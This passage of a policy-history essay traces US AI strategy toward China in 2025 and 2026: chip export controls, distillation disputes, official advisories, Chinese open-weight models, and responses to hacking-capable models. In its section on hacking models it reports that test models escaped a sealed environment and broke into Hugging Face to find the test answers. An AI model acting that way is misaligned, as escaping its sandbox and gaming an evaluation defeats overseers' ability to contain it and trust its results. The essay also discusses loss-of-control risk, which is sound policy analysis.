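| Control of dangerous systems | Not covered | Limited to security of data and access |

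Officials reversed the usual pattern by attaching the most warlike phrase in the debate, "Manhattan Project", to one of the milder programmes. The phrase probably appealed to them because the Energy Department's laboratories descend from the original project, and because it is the standard American shorthand for a large, fast effort. Hendrycks and his co-authors had worried about a conspicuous bid for supremacy that China would feel it had to stop. A scheme to share research data did not pose that danger, although a Chinese official who read only the first paragraph of the order might have thought it did.

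### One race, two chip policies

In his last week in office, Biden extended the chip controls to most of the world. His rule let close allies buy freely, capped sales to most other countries and continued to block sales to China. Trump's officials withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, while the president was in the Gulf agreeing to large sales of AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

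Policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. In April the government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy Biden's rules. In July it allowed the sales again, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent.

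| | Biden, 2022 to January 2025 | Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What winning meant | As large a lead as possible in the most powerful AI | A world that runs on American chips and software |
| Advanced chips for China | Blocked, with loopholes closed each year | Blocked in April, allowed from July, stronger ones announced in December |
| Chips for most other countries | Capped | Promoted |
| View of AGI | Growing concern, partly about China reaching it first | Divided, with senior advisers dismissive |

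Both administrations described a race with China that the United States had to win, but they disagreed about what winning would bring. Biden's policy assumed that the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent advantage, which made every chip sold to China a risk. The Trump administration saw AI as more like electricity, a market in which the seller with the most customers wins and turning customers away is foolish. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at Andreessen's investment firm, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reports. It was premature to call the idea effectively proven wrong, given how the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved in the following months.

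David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Beijing to have a reason to build its own. thezvi had already questioned this kind of reasoning in the debate over the Gulf sales. He pointed out that almost any chip can run almost any model, so buying American chips does not tie a customer to American AI. He also argued that Washington gives something up by selling the chips and should demand concessions in return. Beijing's behaviour also counted against Sacks's argument, because within weeks of the July decision Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20. They seem to have wanted independence more than the chips, and selling more would not obviously change that.

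But some people who did not own Nvidia shares also supported Sacks's view. Hendrycks thought a complete ban could provoke an invasion of Taiwan. Colin Kahl, a senior defence official under Biden, told the Carnegie Endowment that Chinese dominance of the world's AI systems would spread models with the Communist Party's values built in. That is an argument for exporting American models, at least to countries other than China.

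The two policies match company interests fairly well. Anthropic, which bought chips and expected powerful AI soon, favoured tight controls, while Nvidia, which sold chips, opposed them. Each side had allies in government when it prevailed. Jacob Helberg, who had told reporters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, joined the State Department of an administration that let China buy better chips. Whoever had the president's attention could use the idea of a race to defend a policy, so the idea evidently did not determine which policy was chosen.

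### Co-option, deregulation and the case for the strategy

Some critics think the people who warned about AI share the blame for what officials did. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West begin with the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the original Manhattan Project who later helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr thought experts should measure a danger and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested a ceiling of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have taken over that decision. They say these groups invoke an arms race and human extinction to justify putting unreliable systems into weapons and public services, while terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" lose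 the strict meaning engineers gave them.

This charge is about half true of "Superintelligence Strategy." The paper called for faster adoption of military AI, including careful use in command systems, and coauthor Wang's company sold AI to the Pentagon. But on how much risk a society should accept, the paper agreed with Starr. It quoted Compton's limit approvingly and objected that a race would push officials far beyond it.

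The charge of co-option fits the Trump administration less well. Krishnan and Sacks did not cite the risk of extinction as a reason to hurry, because they did not believe AGI was close. They could lower standards without help from people who feared superintelligence, and mostly ignored them. Co-option better describes 2022 to 2024, when officials who took AGI seriously used it to justify controls on chips.

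In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the officials' belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He examines three benefits it is supposed to bring. The first is a lasting lead, but by his figures the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is faster innovation, but he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is security, where he thinks deregulation does the most damage, because unregulated models help propagandists now, may help people make biological weapons later, and could lead to AGI that nobody controls. He argues that if each country reasons this way, all of them become less safe.

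His strongest point is about the lead. R1 had made it vivid, and a lead of a few months leaves little time for anything. His point about innovation is weaker because, as he acknowledges, much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. He also doesn't address the possibility that the gap narrowed because American companies published or sold so much of what they knew, in which case secrecy and chip controls might widen it again.

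Officials had a reasonable case for their policies. American companies were short of electricity, and faster permits would help whether or not AGI was near. Allies would buy AI systems from somebody. Vance was right that stopping alone could leave the country worse off, and no official in Beijing had offered to stop. The plan also preserved the government's ability to test models, which the people running the testing centre had reason to fear losing. Someone who doubts that AGI is coming soon could accept nearly all of these arguments.

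The case does not explain why winning required removing rules on safety reporting. Those rules cost companies little compared with chips and power, and they were the government's main way of finding out whether its assumption about AGI was wrong. Officials who believed the danger was distant had less reason to require early notice of it. Still, a government that is unsure of the timing usually keeps some way of checking, and for most of 2025 Washington depended on companies to volunteer the information.

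### Reactions in China

The Action Plan appeared three days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was there. She told Transformer that at one meeting a Chinese participant brought up the plan's first line and said it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international AI governance at Concordia AI in Beijing, complained more broadly that talk of a race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

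This is thin evidence, because Sacks was repeating one unnamed person, and people who want guardrails have an interest in blaming foreigners for their defeats. The Chinese government did not visibly change course. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, which suited Beijing's wish to look more open than Washington. In August the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through industry and public services. According to Transformer, the plan contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence.

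The participant's complaint is still plausible. Officials in Beijing who want faster development can quote an American document that calls AI a race for dominance, and their opponents have to explain why China should slow down while the United States says it is racing. American officials had used the State Council's 2017 plan in much the same way.

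## AI warnings and government decisions in 2026

In 2025 the US government talked about racing China while agreeing to sell it better chips. The warnings that reached officials in 2026 were more specific, because AI companies had begun to report events on their own systems. The companies complained that Chinese rivals were copying their models, and admitted that some of their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. Officials accused China in response to the complaints and limited American releases in response to the admissions, while the US and Chinese governments began to talk to each other.

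### What the labs complained about

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The memo accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of finding new ways around OpenAI's defences.

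On 23 February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training material in bulk. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

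Anthropic said governments should care because a copied model probably loses the safeguards that stop the original from helping to make biological weapons, and because Chinese labs could pass the copies to the army and the security services. It also defended export controls. It argued that DeepSeek's progress, which many people had taken as proof that the controls had failed, depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them on a large scale required advanced chips.

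This argument suited Anthropic, which had supported export controls for years and competed with the firms it was accusing. But it also partly weakens the case for those controls, since a rival that can buy good training data through fake accounts needs fewer chips to catch up. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the 2022 chip controls and now runs national security policy at Anthropic, gave the company's answer that summer: "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." He was speaking in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. He estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead, and that the lead might be about 18 months without distillation.

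### From complaint to official advisory

The day after OpenAI's memo, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, linked Chinese models to the Chinese army's growing use of civilian AI firms (FDD 2026). On 16 April Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited OpenAI's letter in testimony to the House committee that had received it. The following week the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill on model theft. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed a memorandum accusing entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) describes the memorandum as the first major American response to the companies' complaints.

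This is much better evidence of influence than exists for most of the documents from 2017 to 2025. The complaint went to a named committee, a witness cited it there, and the government repeated an unusual phrase that Anthropic had used two months earlier. Officials may have had their own intelligence, but the order of events makes it hard to believe the labs had no effect.

The measures were mild. The memorandum promised to share information with AI companies, help them develop defences and "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable, but according to The Next Web it came with no sanctions. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and publish a list of them. It would allow the president to freeze their assets but not require it. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a lawyer who had called for sanctions in March defended this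 discretion, arguing that a threat the president can withdraw gives Chinese labs a reason to stop.

He also said that American labs were reluctant to share information about fraudulent accounts for fear of breaking antitrust law, which made it harder to take the coordinated action across the industry that Anthropic had asked for. This obstacle received much less attention. His organisation had asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance. Clear guidance might have helped the labs as much as any accusation against Beijing.

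On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further in a joint advisory on distillation (2026). They named six companies, including Alibaba, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They kept one of Anthropic's caveats, that distillation is a legitimate technique. But Anthropic had written that Chinese progress depended on distillation "in significant part", while the agencies called it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

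The agencies' public evidence doesn't establish how much distillation contributed to the abilities of Chinese models. They inferred its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies found it valuable. Measuring its contribution would require comparing a model trained with distillation to one trained without it. The Just Security article, which favoured sanctions, had acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one lab. Sasha Baker, Chhabra's counterpart at OpenAI, said on the podcast that China had very talented researchers and would have very capable models anyway. In a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, one American official described distillation as Washington's main explanation for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese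 developers called it one factor among several.

The advisory also mistakenly lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the confusion. The error does not undermine the general charge, but it suggests that the agencies put the list together in a hurry.

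The agencies recommended defensive measures to American companies. They advised the labs to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers so that models trained on those answers would be less useful. The last measure could harm honest customers whom a lab mistakes for a Chinese competitor.

| Issue | What the labs asked for or said | What officials did or proposed |
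|---|---|---|
| Sharing evidence | Coordinated action by AI companies, cloud providers and government | Promised to share information in April, published the advisory in September |
| Chips for China | Anthropic wanted to keep strict export controls | Allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions |
| Penalties | Anthropic's post named none | A House committee approved a bill allowing sanctions |
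| Importance of distillation | "In significant part" (Anthropic), a "leg up" (Baker) | "The core" of Chinese strategy |

The labs had wanted the government to take up their complaint, so this was not capture. But the administration left out the part of Anthropic's advice that would have cost American business the most, which left it free to accuse China of theft and still let Nvidia sell chips there.

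### Chinese models in American companies

Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their AI models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. American companies had begun using these open-weight models because they were cheap and good enough. In March 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the congressional commission that had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, published a paper on this called *Two Loops*. *Two Loops* described the United States and China as "locked in a contest" that would shape the balance of power for decades, and argued that open models and Chinese manufacturing strengthened each other.

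John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two House committees, opened an investigation on 29 April, six days after the White House memorandum. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to the delivery company DoorDash. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November, found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy and that the United States had nothing competitive at the same price. The chairs drew on hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories and talks with the three companies, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

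According to one finding, much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models", the exact words of Anthropic's February post. The chairs began their foreword by writing that the United States "has seen this movie before". Chhabra had used almost the same expression about Chinese subsidies on the podcast that summer. That expression is a cliché and proves nothing alone, but the wording shared with Anthropic's post is harder to attribute to chance.

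The chairs had Huawei in mind. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned about the Chinese company's telephone equipment, but small rural carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The comparison is useful on cost, since a business that builds its software around one model will find it expensive to change. It works less well on spying, because telephone networks rely on their supplier for maintenance, whereas a company can run a downloaded model on its own servers without contacting the developer. The developer might still have hidden something in the model, and the chairs warn that its behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Researchers take that possibility seriously, but such a warning is difficult to disprove. Team B, the outside group that reviewed the CIA's Soviet estimates in 1976, reasoned similarly about a submarine-hunting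 method for which it found no evidence.

The labs did not ask for a ban on Chinese open models. On the podcast, Baker and Chhabra both said that a healthy market would include open models. When the host, Colin Kahl, asked whether Washington would restrict Chinese ones, Baker talked about building a common way to test models from every country. The labs would gain from a ban, because the cheap Chinese models undercut the expensive closed models they sell. But they might lose from the chairs' other proposal, to subsidise American open models, because those would also compete with theirs.

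Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see the whole sequence as a technical dispute that Washington turned into a new round of technology controls because it was uneasy about China's open models. The order of events supports the link between the dispute and the controls, but not the motive.

### Amodei's essay

In January Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses had suddenly appeared, and wrote that a competent official would probably call it the most serious national security threat in a century. The dangers he listed included AI systems that escape control, terrorists with new weapons, governments that use AI to seize power, and mass unemployment.

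Amodei advised against selling China advanced chips or the machines to make them. At home, he wanted limited rules, beginning with laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices. He thought democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out mass surveillance of a country's own citizens and urged great caution with weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

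This resembles Kennan's closing advice in the Long Telegram that Americans should not become like those with whom they were coping. Kennan's advice was too general to rule out any particular policy, but Amodei's was specific enough to conflict with a government demand. In February the Defense Department insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The essay didn't cause the dispute, which concerned company terms of use that predate it, but this is a clear case of officials wanting an author's technology and rejecting his limits.

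The administration had already rejected Amodei's position on chips when it approved the H200 sales in December. Officials who shared his fear of China could quote him on the danger, but there was no sign that the essay changed the policy.

### Warnings about models that hack

Officials reacted differently when the danger came from American models. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had decided that a new model, Mythos, was too good at finding security flaws for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

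The administration acted as if it could license AI models, though no law let it. Leicht writes in the commentary *Locked Down* that officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Glasswing and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. They also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which took it off the market entirely. Anthropic returned it to the market after long negotiations, in which it had to demonstrate that its filters could block dangerous requests. An executive order on AI and cybersecurity then made the NSA responsible for deciding which models raise national security concerns, and set up a voluntary process for the government to examine them for about four weeks before release.

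According to Leicht, David Sacks fought the first version of the order and won only a short delay and a shorter review period. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had heard from small banks worried about cyberattacks, opposed Sacks. Sacks had prevailed on chips in 2025, when the people asking for restraint were mostly analysts and AI companies. This time bankers were complaining, and a Treasury secretary could hardly ignore them. That supports the view that coalitions matter more than texts, although the banks presumably learned of the danger from publications by Anthropic and others.

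Anthropic had warned that its models were dangerous in the wrong hands and proposed a gradual, supervised release. Officials accepted the warning, slowed the release more than the company wanted, and then applied export controls, which the company had recommended using against China, to one of Anthropic's own products. This capture was unusual because officials used the warning to be more cautious at home, whereas in every earlier case they had used the alarm to act more aggressively towards a rival.

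Anthropic did not object much in public. On the podcast, Chhabra said it was commendable that the government wanted to test models itself. He said officials were now asking for tests before release, checks on safeguards, a say in who gets early access, and a plan for when somebody claims to have defeated a model's safeguards. He wanted the rules to be predictable. Baker thought the government should have ten times as many experts.

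Democrats in Congress wanted public scrutiny. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) sent OpenAI questions about how it secured its testing, and on 10 August a letter released by Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked the Speaker for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Leicht thought decisions were instead becoming more secret. The government planned to classify its list of sensitive models, and the White House had just declined to publish its framework for regulating them. He predicted that officials would keep overreaching and then partly retreating, each time leaving some new control in place. The pattern fits securitization theory, because officials claimed emergency powers over a danger they had first heard about from the companies.

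Much of this rests on the account of Leicht, a commentator who dislikes centralised power. But Kahl, who presumably had his own sources, also said on the podcast that the administration had held back Mythos and Fable and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

### Does private notice help?

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first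 half of 2027.

The notice gave the government time to prepare. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change. American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* in The Record. The notice also gave the NSA a chance to intervene. According to Digg's summary of a *New York Times* report, the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, except for a small team working in coordination with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, though they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

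The NSA has mixed motives here because it protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, and a weakness is more useful to codebreakers if it is unpublished. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs.

Four warnings from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison.

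| Warning | Who heard first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek copying OpenAI's models, 2025 | OpenAI raised it privately | No major response until the companies complained openly in 2026 |
| Release of Fable 5, 2026 | The administration felt left out, according to Leicht | Export controls that took the model off the market |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, which detected the intruder itself | Questions from Congress and outside investigations |
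| Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026 | The American government | Advice to sensitive networks before publication, and a reported request to pause |

Early notice seems to have helped when there was a practical step to take, such as replacing old encryption. It didn't help in 2025, when OpenAI asked the government to confront a foreign company, and public complaints worked much better. The Fable 5 case suggests that officials are harsher when they feel surprised. The comparison is weak, though, because the four dangers differed in kind and officials had become more worried about AI by the end of the period. Nobody can yet say whether the December notice made anyone safer.

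### The talks with Beijing

In July, according to Reuters, Chinese officials meeting American counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. In September, the month of the advisory, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China, in its account of the meeting, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

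Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, by Voice of America, reports that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included this agreement. The 2024 Lima meeting, by contrast, left a written record of what Biden and Xi had agreed about nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions than the Lima agreement, so it would matter more if the two governments wrote it down.

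The talks are easier to connect with events than with any document. A channel for AI incidents made obvious sense a few weeks after American models had broken into other organisations' computers, and Beijing has its own reasons to worry about capable models. Chhabra thought the Communist Party's need for control might eventually lead it to stop Chinese companies from publishing their strongest models. Bessent appears on the cautious side in both the domestic dispute and the talks, which may be the nearest thing to a link between them.

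In *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, published in The Cipher Brief before one of the meetings, a former national security official made the case for talks. He argued that AI has no single threshold that gives a country a permanent advantage, and that the precedent to follow was Cold War arms control, not the Manhattan Project. He wanted narrow controls on dangerous uses, enforceable safety agreements, and help for workers who lose their jobs.

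In October, between the September and November summits, the philosophers and political scientists Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) gave a fuller argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They identify three dangers in a race: the United States might lose it, it might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI that wins it. They consider the third the worst and the least familiar to students of arms races. They reject Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead would give time for safety, partly because it assumes that Washington would use the time that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

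They also argue that Americans have largely invented the race. China does not publicly talk or behave as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and Washington's willingness to sell China H200 chips suggests that the United States isn't consistently racing either. They worry that talk of a race will persuade Beijing to start one.

Rendall and colleagues recognise that a ban on superintelligence would be hard to verify. Their main, more modest recommendation is that governments do safety research together or, failing that, share their own results. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. For the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The analogy is imperfect because some methods for making AI systems follow instructions also make them more useful, whereas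 a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Officials who think they are in a race would therefore want to know which results they could share safely.

They think a preventive attack on a rival's data centres is fairly unlikely for now, partly because political leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. The same complacency leaves governments unprepared for losing control of it. A warning that removes the complacency could therefore make governments better prepared for a loss of control but also quicker to attack a rival.

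### How hawks and advocates of restraint read the year

Security hawks think 2026 proved them right. American labs caught Chinese companies copying their models on a huge scale, while American businesses adopted those companies' products without much thought. Chhabra estimated that distillation had cut the American lead by at least half. He thought even a lead of six to nine months mattered a great deal for cyberattacks, because the country that is ahead can find and repair its weak points first. Hawks complain that the government did too little. Just Security published the case for sanctions in March, but the April measures imposed none.

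Advocates of restraint see the same events as a cycle of alarm that enriches American companies and hardens Chinese attitudes. An article in The Cipher Brief put the American lead at only two or three months, despite years of export controls. It concluded that the controls were failing and that the contest would depend on who uses AI most widely. Anthropic would reply that distillation explains the small gap. The two sides also disagree about the size of the gap, and nobody seems to have measured it neutrally.

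The deeper disagreement is about what China could do with a lead in AI. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, argue that a gap between great powers matters only if it is large enough to threaten the American homeland, and that nuclear deterrence keeps the homeland secure. If they are right, most of the year's alarm about China was misplaced. Their argument would fail if AI could find submarines and mobile missiles well enough to let a country disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Rendall and colleagues report that specialists disagree about whether it could, and a government that is unsure has some reason to pay for a lead.

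These writers mean different things by restraint. Lonergan and Jensen want lighter regulation and a large domestic build-up of data centres, and they praise the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for both. Rendall and colleagues blame the administration for neglecting safety while it raced to develop AI. An official could therefore cite "restraint" to support deregulation and ignore the advice to avoid provoking China, much as earlier officials kept Kennan's diagnosis and dropped his limits.

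### No new founding document

Both camps borrowed from the Cold War, but neither had an equivalent of the Long Telegram or NSC-68. *The Longer Telegram*, which an anonymous former official published in 2021 through the Atlantic Council, a think tank, set out a strategy for dealing with China's leadership, not for AI. OpenAI came close to the tone of NSC-68 on 26 May, when its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote to congressional leaders that frontier AI systems "are now strategic assets". But the letter was a company's case for more computing power, and no official could easily adopt it as a national strategy.

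Such a document might not help. Lonergan and Jensen think grand strategy has often been an illusion, and that a state's incentives and spending matter more than its stated vision. In 2026 the Treasury, the NSA, the Commerce Department and several congressional committees were each responding to a different AI danger. A single paper might have forced them to rank those dangers, as Eisenhower's budget ceiling forced his advisers to do in the 1950s. It might also have described them all as one contest with China, roughly as NSC-68 described the dangers of 1950 as one contest with the Soviet Union.

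When Kahl asked his guests to recommend something to read, Chhabra chose *AI 2027*. He thought it had aged well, might even have underestimated the pace of progress, and captured how a government would think about some of the risks. In the story, the White House decides that, because of China, it cannot slow down.
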